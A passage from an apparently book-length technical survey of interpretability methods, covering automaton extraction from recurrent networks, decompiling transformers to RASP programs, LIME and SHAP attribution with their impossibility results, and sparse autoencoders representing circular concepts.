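All four rows differ, and the four-state automaton built from them is correct. $L^*$ separates two states only when some continuation gives different answers, so it uses the definition of a state that Kolen insisted on.

Weiss and colleagues used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. They answered each membership query by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run a network on infinitely many strings, so the team built a second, rougher automaton by dividing up the network's state space, starting with a single region.

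The program steps through the two automata together until it finds a conflict, then runs the network on the strings that produced it. If the $L^*$ automaton is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions and starts the comparison again. The first split creates up to about 1,000 regions, because otherwise the two automata may match too soon, while both are very small and wrong.

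This procedure removes some of the arbitrariness that Kolen criticised, because the program adds a region only when the network's answers require it. Every state in the final automaton also has a concrete input to justify it. But two automata can agree with each other and still differ from the network, and the method can only return a finite automaton.

### From Tomita's grammars to brackets

The standard planted test in this field consists of seven languages over 0 and 1 that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The even-even language above is the fifth. All seven are regular, meaning a finite automaton can recognise them, and none needs more than five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each language and recovered the right automaton from each network in under two seconds.

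They also generated 54 random automata with five or ten states and trained a network on each. In 36 cases, the extraction converged on exactly the intended language within 30 seconds. In one case, it converged on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

In a string of balanced brackets, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later on, as in (()()). To check such a string, a machine has to track how many brackets are open. If the nesting never goes deeper than $d$, it needs $d+2$ states: one for each depth from 0 to $d$, and one for strings that have already failed. A depth limit of 8 requires ten states. Without a limit, no finite number of states is enough, but a single counter is. The machine adds 1 for each opening bracket, subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, rejects if the count drops below zero, and accepts if it ends at zero.

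Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced brackets with letters scattered among them, nested up to 11 deep. During extraction, $L^*$ produced an automaton that was correct up to some depth. Each counterexample with deeper nesting then led to an automaton that was correct one level deeper. The automata reached depth 8 within the 400-second limit. When the researchers looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata reached only depth 2 for one network and 3 for the other.

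Each step of this process reduces the error without bringing the automaton closer to the general rule. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on 99.98% of the nearly 45,000 training strings. That score looks as good as the results on Tomita's grammars, even though an automaton limited to depth 8 misclassifies every balanced string that goes deeper.

### Which networks counted

The two bracket networks were of different types, a GRU and an LSTM. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explained why the type matters. An LSTM updates each number in its memory by the formula

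$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t.$$

If the network sets $f_t$ and $i_t$ to 1 and $\tilde{c}_t$ to +1 or −1, the number goes up or down by one at each step, so it works as a counter. A GRU uses

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t,$$

where $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the result never leaves that range. A GRU can squeeze some counting into the range, but at limited precision it can't count without bound.

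They tested this on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, using small networks with ten numbers in each state vector and training strings with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM answered correctly up to $n = 256$, and in a plot of its activations, particular numbers rose with each a and fell with each b. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many at $n = 39$, well within its training range.

Even the LSTM was an imperfect counter. In the paper's illustration, a network that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b would be off by a whole unit after 100 of each. This kind of drift explains why, beyond 256 of each, the LSTM began to reject correct strings and accept those with one extra b. An ideal counter describes this network much better than any small automaton does, but that description also fails on long enough strings.

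The networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on brackets were different from these small ones. Their GRU had overfitted. The second-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, and the next automaton no longer described balanced brackets to any depth. The extraction from their LSTM found no such string before it ran out of time. The LSTM may have learned to count, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Up to depth 8, the extracted automata showed no difference between the two networks.

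### When the network learned another rule

An extracted automaton can also misdescribe a network when the intended rule is regular, because the network may not have learned that rule. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Early in the extraction, they found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After about three minutes, $L^*$ produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The time limit expired during the next refinement. The researchers suspected that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned, though an unfinished search can't separate residual error from estimation error.

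Another of their networks was trained to recognise strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds $L^*$ proposed exactly the intended automaton. The program kept searching, and 85 seconds later it found that the network did not match this automaton, because the network accepted "aca11", which contains no digit except 1. When time ran out, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set.

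In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 recurrent networks and concluded that extracting automata by clustering is more stable than extracting them with $L^*$, especially when the networks are imperfectly trained. For the fifth Tomita grammar, which needs four states, $L^*$ sometimes returned automata with more than 200 states, while clustering mostly gave fewer than ten. On bracket languages, automata from $L^*$ sometimes did worse than chance.

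But Dave and colleagues judged the automata by their accuracy on strings from the intended grammar. If a network has learned the grammar imperfectly, a simpler automaton may be closer to the grammar but further from the network. The researcher also sets the number of clusters, so it's unsurprising that clustering returns few states. Still, Dave and colleagues found that $L^*$ depended heavily on the counterexamples it started with, which is a reason for caution about that method.

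### A grammar that allows nesting

One way to handle brackets is to use a richer language, such as a visibly pushdown grammar. It labels some symbols in advance as opening and others as closing, and can describe nesting of unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can do. A grammar for balanced brackets takes only two rules.

In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) examined a method that learns such grammars from networks. Every string such a grammar generates is properly nested, so the method records badly nested strings as rejected without running the network on them. They applied it to a transformer that another researcher had trained on brackets, and it returned exactly the two correct rules.

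They then added a check that runs the network on the badly nested strings that come up during learning. The transformer accepted 33 of the first 78. When they let the learner use these answers, it ran 12,001 such tests, and the transformer accepted the string in 9,535 of them (79%). Some of the accepted strings had too many opening brackets and others had too many closing ones. The tests weren't a random sample, so 79% is not an overall error rate, but even one acceptance shows that no grammar of this kind describes the network.

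Da Silva and Yovine also ran the check on 15 planted languages from the original method's test suite. It found no errors in 24,228 tests, because all 15 languages contain only properly nested strings, for which the method's shortcut can't cause an error. Querying the transformer more didn't fix the final grammar. The learner's internal automaton grew from 2 to 53 states, but the grammar extracted from it, which now had 259 mostly useless rules, still described only balanced brackets.

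### Programs from transformers

At each position, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier positions, instead of carrying a single state vector from symbol to symbol. RASP is a family of small programming languages designed around this mechanism. A RASP program can select earlier positions, combine their information, and transform the result at each position separately.

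*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning trained transformers into such programs. The method first translates the whole network into an exact but often enormous program. It then removes every line it can while keeping the program's predictions the same as the network's on at least 90% of inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the first step turned a one-layer network into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines. The second step reduced both to equivalent three-line programs that count the characters and output the most common one.

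Transformers contain normalisation steps that rescale each list of activations by an amount that depends on the list. The exact translation requires simplifying each of these steps to a fixed linear formula. The method fails if this changes the network's behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks they found networks that also worked on the longer strings, and they extracted short programs from such networks for all eight. On the other three (parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols) both the networks and the extraction failed.

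They also used 17 regular languages. Networks worked on longer strings for 14 of these, and the method found short programs for 9 of the 14. Tomita's grammars were among the 17, so we can set the results beside those for recurrent networks:

| Tomita grammar | Automaton from GRU (Weiss and colleagues) | Transformer's accuracy, lengths 101–150 | Short program (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
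| 1: only 1s | recovered | 100% | found |
| 2: 10 repeated | recovered | 100% | found |
| 3: no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | recovered | 88.3% | not found |
| 4: no 000 | recovered | 100% | not found |
| 5: even numbers of 0s and 1s | recovered | 21.6% | not found |
| 6: difference between the counts divisible by 3 | recovered | 2.3% | not found |
| 7: up to four blocks, 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s | recovered | 100% | found |

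For grammars 3, 5 and 6, the transformer had not fully learned the rule. For grammar 4, the transformer got every test string right but behaved differently once its normalisation steps were made linear. The same thing happened with brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12. A short program for depth 3 surely exists, so the failure must come from the method or from how that network computes the answer.

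The program for depth 4 shows how much the choice of language affects the explanation. A finite automaton for this task moves between six states, whereas the extracted program compares the totals of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are open, and allows the string to end only if the totals are equal.

When extraction fails on a network that can't handle longer strings, Huang and colleagues infer that the network probably relies on something messier than a short program. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the method can also fail on a network that does follow a short program. They examined six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths and poor beyond them. When they required programs to match only at training lengths, the normalisation problem disappeared for three of the networks, but the other three still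 could not be simplified.

They also trained ten networks with different random starting weights on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. The method's success on a network was closely but not perfectly linked to whether that network worked on longer strings. All ten networks for one copying task worked on longer strings, but the method succeeded on only seven. On a task with interleaved sequences, it succeeded on two networks even though none of the ten worked on longer strings.

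### Rules inside a language model

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short RASP program, though parts of one might. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) formally translates the kind of transformer used in language models into automata with numerical weights on their transitions, but concludes that using automata to verify practical language models is not yet feasible.

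Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that predict when features are active in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The features are directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the outputs of the model's attention mechanism. The basic rule has the form "if X appeared earlier and the current word is Y, the feature is active". For example, one feature is active on "then" if "If" appeared earlier. With 24,576 input features, there are over 600 million possible pairs of them, so the researchers used the model's weights to narrow these down to 10,000 candidates for each output feature.

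Around 100 such rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. But these rules can only give reasons for a feature to be active. One feature is normally active on the "com" at the end of a web address, but not when "twitter" appears earlier, because "twitter" draws attention away from the "://" that activates the feature. Friedman and colleagues found signs of such absence rules for at least a quarter of the features even in the first layer. They also found features that depend on how many times a word has appeared.

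Their scoring method makes these omissions hard to notice. For each feature, they tested the rules on the inputs that activated it most strongly and on random inputs that didn't activate it. A random input is unlikely to be a Twitter address, so wrongly predicting activity on "twitter.com" barely lowers a rule's score. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours rules that catch every active case over rules that avoid false alarms.

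## Importance scores that add up

The rules in the last section describe when a feature is active. An importance score describes how much one input adds to one output, like the 0.15 that LIME gave the word "Posting". LIME and SHAP, the two best-known scoring methods, both give additive explanations but compute the scores differently.

### A local fit and an average

When the inputs are numbers, LIME's weighted sum is a flat surface fitted to the model's outputs on altered copies near the original input. The fit can be close even if the model isn't additive. For the product $x_1x_2$ near the point (1,1), the sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is off by exactly $(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$, which is at most 0.01 in size if both inputs stay within 0.1 of 1. *The Limits of AI Explainability* proves more generally that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate over a chosen range.

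But someone has to choose how much less the more distant copies count, and the scores depend on that choice. Suppose again that each input is +1 or −1, and that flipping an input multiplies a copy's weight by $w$, so a copy with both inputs flipped has weight $w^2$. The best additive fit to the product at (1,1) then gives each input a score of $(1-w)/(1+w)$. The scores are zero if all copies count equally, and they approach 1 as the weight of flipped copies approaches zero.

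SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a value function $v(J)$, the model's average output when the features in the set $J$ keep their actual values and the others vary. With $d$ features, the score of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J \cup \{j\}) - v(J)\bigr).$$

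If we reveal the features one at a time in a random order, the score of feature $j$ is the average change in the model's expected output when we reveal $j$. The scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output.

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so the number of values $v(J)$ doubles with each extra feature and passes a million at 20 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so software usually approximates it.

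According to the same survey, the scores depend heavily on the value function. Suppose $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and the model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. If the hidden features vary independently of the revealed ones, $x_1$ gets all the credit. If they vary as they do in the data, revealing $x_2$ also reveals $x_1$, so each feature gets half the credit. The calculations below use independent variation, the more common choice.

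### Equal scores for different models

We can compare the product $x_1x_2$ with the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$ at the point (1,1), where both models output 1. Each input is again +1 or −1 with equal chance.

| Features revealed | Expected product | Expected average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

For the product, revealing $x_1$ first leaves the expected output unchanged, and revealing it second raises the expected output by 1. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the mean of these two changes, one half. For the average, revealing $x_1$ adds one half in either position, so both inputs score one half in both models. But flipping $x_1$ changes the product to −1 and the average to 0.

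LIME can also give the average and the product the same scores. The average gets scores of one half for any $w$, and the product gets the same scores when $w$ is one third. The two fits then differ only in their constant terms.

The problem is even clearer with logical rules. Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. One model outputs 1 if both inputs are present, and another outputs 1 if at least one is. When both are present, each input's Shapley value is again one half in both models. Removing one input changes the first model's output to 0 but leaves the second's at 1.

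Comparing explanations of several inputs can reveal an interaction that no single list of scores would show. At (1,−1), the product gives $x_1$ a score of −1/2, although only $x_2$ has changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that each feature's SHAP score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own value. If the score of $x_1$ changes while $x_1$ stays the same, the model must therefore contain an interaction.

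### Testing additive explainers on additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran an early large test of how interactions affect these methods. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features. Each formula was a sum of terms, and each term used one, two or three features, so the researchers could calculate every term's exact contribution to the output. (The division into terms is partly a matter of notation. One of their sample formulas counts $\log(x_1x_4)$ as an interaction, although it equals $\log|x_1| + \log|x_4|$ wherever it is defined.)

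They tested five explainers: LIME; SHAP; a version of SHAP for correlated features; MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of a random forest; and partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies. All five made larger errors on formulas with more features, more interactions and more features per interaction. SHAP did best overall and produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, compared with 39% for LIME. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because the large formulas it could explain were simple.

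They then trained additive models on real data, some of them sums of smooth curves (generalised additive models, or GAMs) and others sums of small neural networks. The errors below are cosine distances, which are 0 when the scores point in the same direction as the true contributions and 1 when the two are at right angles. The last column measures how closely the explainer's features match the model's terms.

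| Data | Model | SHAP error | LIME error | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.979 |
| Boston house prices | networks | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.979 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk | GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.971 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk | networks | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.971 |
| FICO credit applications | GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.659 |
| FICO credit applications | networks | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.659 |
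| MNIST handwritten digits | convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.500 |

SHAP does far better than LIME on this test, but the test defines a contribution in a way that favors SHAP. Take the model $x^2$ at $x = 1$, where the true contribution is 1. SHAP returns 1 minus the average of $x^2$, and the test adds that average back, which gives 1. A very local LIME fit finds the correct slope, 2, and the test multiplies it by $x$, which gives 2. The test leaves out the constant in LIME's formula, −1, because it doesn't belong to any feature. A perfect local fit therefore has an error of 100%. We can't tell from the published errors how much of LIME's poor result comes from this conversion.

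Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the explainers that best predicted the models' outputs gave the most accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 1, depending on the model and the data, so predicting the output well did not guarantee accurate contributions.

### Pooling the scores of features that interact

An explainer that gives one score per feature has no single score to compare with a term like $x_1x_2$. The MatchEffects algorithm solves this by linking each term in the model to every score that shares a feature with it, then comparing the totals within each linked group. If the model is $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the algorithm compares the sum of the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the value of $x_1x_2$, and the score for $x_3$ with the value of $x_3$.

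Comparison would be impossible without some such rule, but the rule also stops penalizing the explainer for what it cannot separate. At (1,1), the product contributes 1, so any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect, including 1/2 and 1/2, 1 and 0, and 5 and −4.

Exact Shapley values would have no error on this test, whatever the interactions. A term that doesn't use a feature adds nothing to that feature's Shapley value, so the scores within a linked group add up to the group's true contribution minus its average, and the test adds the average back. SHAP's rising error on models with more interactions must therefore be estimation error, which comes from the software's approximations, such as trying only some subsets of features. The pooling has removed the residual error that additive scores have on a product.

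Carmichael and Scheirer saw that people could exploit this by crediting the entire output to one group containing every feature. Such an explanation would get a perfect score but be useless. They also warned that the comparison would be inconsequential for most deep networks, where all the features interact. They therefore proposed the match measure in the table's last column. For each linked pair of a term and a score, it divides the number of features they share by the number that appear in either, then averages the results. The match is 1 if every term uses one feature, and $1/n$ if there is a single term that uses $n$ features.

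The match was close to 1 on the Boston and COMPAS data, so the models contained few interactions and the theory predicts SHAP's tiny errors. The match was exactly 0.5 on the digits, because each of the network's terms combined two pixels. The error of 0.049 there measures how well SHAP estimated each pair's total, but not whether it divided the credit sensibly between the pixels.

Carmichael and Scheirer concluded that additive explainers don't reliably explain even additive models, and that a method that fails on such models shouldn't be expected to succeed on ordinary networks. That argument is sound, but a method's success on additive models wouldn't show that it works on ordinary networks.

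### Choosing the correct answer

They also objected to earlier tests that used the coefficients of a linear regression as the correct scores. Suppose the model is $5x$, and $x$ has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 in the data. At $x = 6$, there are four reasonable numbers:

- The coefficient is 5.
- The contribution to the output is $5 \times 6 = 30$.
- The exact SHAP score is $5 \times (6-4) = 10$, because SHAP measures from the average.
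- The LIME coefficient is $5 \times 3 = 15$, because LIME first rescales the data to a standard deviation of 1.

Both methods would fail a test whose correct answer is 5, even though each describes the model perfectly. Carmichael and Scheirer convert both results to 30 before comparing them. This conversion works for a straight line.

Zhou and Shah found that success can also depend on what kind of answer the researcher plants. They gave film reviews random labels, then edited the text so that only the edits predicted the label. In one version they added a single word at the start or end, such as "terrible" or "excellent". In another they added a sentence, such as "A total waste of time." In a third they replaced common words throughout the review, for example turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They measured the share of planted words that appeared among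 the same number of top-scoring words.

| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Testing only single added words would make the problem look nearly solved. The lower results are harder to interpret, because the researchers planted the answers in the data. A network could recognise the added sentence from the word "waste" alone, and an explanation that highlighted only that word would be faithful but score lower. Replaced words give the network many clues to the same label, so deleting one may change very little, as in the model that needs at least one of its inputs. This could explain why the deletion method did so badly.

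Zhou and Shah also ran versions in which they edited only the reviews with one of the labels. A network can recognise the unedited reviews by the absence of a planted word, but an explanation that scores the words in a review can't score a missing word, so they had to leave the unedited reviews out of the results.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* uses importance scores as its correct answers and finds them by changing one part at a time. For the model that needs at least one of two inputs, both correct scores would be zero when both inputs are present, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output. The exact Shapley values, one half for each input, would count as wrong, although neither pair of scores describes the rule.

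The framework's test on tables of numbers was based on the effect of a small change in each feature, which suited the gradient method. SHAP instead measured the effect of moving each feature from zero to its actual value, and got a similarity of 0.601 out of 1.

Another of its tests turns the outlines of birds into sequences of up to 1,251 distances from a central point. SHAP treated every point as a separate feature and got a similarity of 0.007. RISE, which masks random stretches of the sequence, got the highest similarity, 0.522. The paper attributes SHAP's failure partly to the assumption that neighbouring points are independent, though SHAP was also given only a small set of background examples.

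### Scores for pairs and triples

The obvious way to enlarge the language is to add scores for combinations of features:

$$a + \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \dots$$

The product now gets a score of 1 for the pair and zero for everything else, while the average gets one half for each input and zero for the pair. The two functions therefore no longer have the same scores, and the error is gone.

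The difficulty is the number of terms. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. With 1,000 words, there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. Nobody can read such a list, and estimating every entry would take far too many runs of the model.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It estimates a language model's output for every possible way of masking parts of the text. On long inputs, it identified influential parts better than every single-feature method tested. On questions that people can answer from at most three sentences, it also recovered the combinations of sentences people had labelled as relevant, and did so more often than other interaction scores. The second result is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because a language model may not use the same sentences as a person.

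The method can handle about 1,000 features but needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the fact that when a large combination of features matters in a language model, smaller combinations within it often matter too. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked text and uses the trees to identify the important combinations. Across four datasets, it reconstructed the models' outputs 20% more faithfully than single-feature scores did.

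Parity breaks that pattern, because only the full set of inputs has a nonzero score. When a decision tree is grown one split at a time, no first split improves its predictions, so there is no basis for choosing the right feature. The shortcut works only if the network's interactions also produce nonzero scores for smaller sets of inputs, as Butler found they often do.

### Impossibility results and replies

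Several theorems limit what we can learn from importance scores, even when they are computed exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some reference data. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one, have these properties.

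Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The theorem covers any rule for deciding this from the feature's score alone. Let the sensitivity be the rule's worst-case chance of correctly detecting one behaviour, and the specificity its worst-case chance of correctly recognising the other. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin flip also achieves.

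The proof is easiest to see with one input, whose score is the model's output at $x$ minus its average output. If a model's output rises near $x$, we can give it any score we like by changing only its output farther from $x$, which shifts the average. We can do the same with a model whose output falls near $x$, so the two can have identical scores. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent both.

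Misreading Shapley values can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which even a value of exactly zero doesn't imply.

Trained networks may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of small changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing.

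The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient still answers questions about sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend the more direct approach of running the model on many altered inputs and checking the outputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether it changes by 0.01 when a feature changes by up to 0.05. By their formula, five runs detect such a change with 92% probability. With ten features changing together, detecting it takes about 20,000 runs.

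Günther and colleagues ask what a reader learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on a random sample of other inputs. SHAP scores are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use one feature. SHAP then recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but only at the feature's current value, and a deep enough tree can give any output at other values. So even when the explanation language can express the model, an explanation that covers a single input may be uninformative.

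The same scores become informative when the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth 3, for example, has at most eight different outputs, so learning about some of them restricts the rest. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying explanations together with evidence that the model is simple or stable. They set a low standard, counting an explanation as informative if it rules out even a little behaviour near the input.

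Correlated features cause a separate problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Retraining can produce an equally good model that ranks the features in the opposite order, so a stable ranking without ties would be wrong about one of the two models. In a lender's model, for instance, income could be the top factor after one training run and debt-to-income ratio after the next.

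The proposed remedy is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This gives a stable account of what the training procedure tends to produce. But a rejected applicant wants to know about the one model the lender used, and the average may be wrong for that model.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) defends Shapley values, arguing that SHAP's known failures come from the usual value function, not from Shapley's formula, and proposes a logic-based replacement for that function. A better value function may well stop SHAP from crediting irrelevant features, but one number per feature still can't describe an interaction. Shapley's formula splits the total equally between interchangeable inputs, so the product and the average will still get the same scores whenever they have the same total at (1,1).

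## Sparse feature directions and curved representations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also produces a sum, but it adds up directions inside the network rather than scores for parts of the input. The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide this hypothesis into two claims. One is that each concept lies along a single line in activation space. The other is that an activation is the sum of a few such concepts:

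$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $f_i$ is a nonnegative number measuring how strongly that concept is present.

The formal definition in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds two conditions: there are far more directions than the activation has numbers, and any two directions are nearly at right angles. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more if small overlaps are acceptable. Researchers call this way of fitting in more concepts than dimensions superposition. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

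### How the autoencoder finds directions

If the hypothesis holds, explaining an activation means finding the directions and their strengths. An SAE does this in two steps, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds constants and applies a function $\sigma$ to produce a long list of coefficients. In the simplest SAEs, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its coefficient and adds up the results. These columns are the directions in the dictionary.

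Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the average, over many activations, of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activation. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The columns usually have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its coefficients and lengthening the columns to compensate.

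*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this penalty has the drawback of tying the choice of which entries are active to the size of their coefficients. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation. Without remedies, up to 90% of the entries in very large dictionaries never become active. Researchers cut this share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, but an entry that becomes active may still not match anything the model uses.

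### Days on a circle

Engels and colleagues examined SAEs for GPT-2 and for Mistral 7B, a larger open language model. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, then plotted the activations rebuilt from one group at a time. In both models, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and another showed the months.

A circle's two dimensions don't by themselves contradict the hypothesis, because they could be two separate concepts. Engels and colleagues ask whether a feature splits into simpler parts. It does if the parts vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or if they are never active together, like breeds of dog. The two coordinates of a circle aren't independent, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical ones. The weekday group in GPT-2 was also harder to split than typical groups.

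Other concepts seem to lie on curves and surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about eight billion weights. They found that it represents years along a helix and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. They call such shapes manifolds, though they admit that real activations may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

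### The circle by hand

Take a circle of radius 1 and leave out the constants. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so two directions can only reach the points between them. Three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° are enough for the whole circle. For any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 120°,

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta) = \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\sin(120^\circ - \theta)\,d_1 + \tfrac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\sin\theta\,d_2.$$

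Neither coefficient is negative, so the reconstruction is exact. At 60°, for example, both coefficients are 1. The other two thirds of the circle work the same way, so three directions, two active at a time, can reconstruct every point.

An ordinary encoder can't compute these coefficients, because each one follows a different linear formula on either side of its direction. With four directions instead of three, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the coefficients are the positive parts of $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $-\cos\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. A ReLU encoder computes these exactly, and at most two are active at once.

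If only one direction can be active at a time and the $n$ directions are evenly spaced around the circle, the hardest point to reconstruct lies halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. Its best reconstruction has length $\cos(\pi/n)$ and an error of $\sin(\pi/n)$.

| Directions | Worst error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.707 | 50% |
| 7 | 0.434 | 18.8% |
| 16 | 0.195 | 3.8% |
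| 32 | 0.098 | 0.96% |

It takes 32 directions to bring the squared error below 1% everywhere. Each direction responds to a narrow arc, so someone reading the dictionary one entry at a time will see 32 separate concepts.

Training tends to favour the longer list, if there is room for it, because the penalty on its coefficients is lower. With three directions, the coefficients add up to about 1.65 on average, but with 32 the single coefficient is always close to 1. Engels and colleagues give a similar argument for why an SAE will probably use many entries to represent a circle.

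The three directions have no residual error and the 32 have almost none, so measuring this error doesn't reveal any mismatch. The problem comes from reading each direction as one concept.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues replace the linear hypothesis with a broader one, the additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each activation is a sum of points, one from each of the few active shapes $\mathcal{M}_i$. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear hypothesis.

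An SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of directions rebuilds all of it. The group may have no more members than the shape's flat surroundings have dimensions, which means two for a circle. Otherwise the SAE tiles the shape, with different entries covering different regions, much as different cells in a rat's brain respond to different places in a room. Tiling can take two forms, shattering and dilution:

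| | Directions for one shape | Active at a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | few | the same group everywhere |
| Shattering | many | one or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | many | several redundant ones, in overlapping groups |

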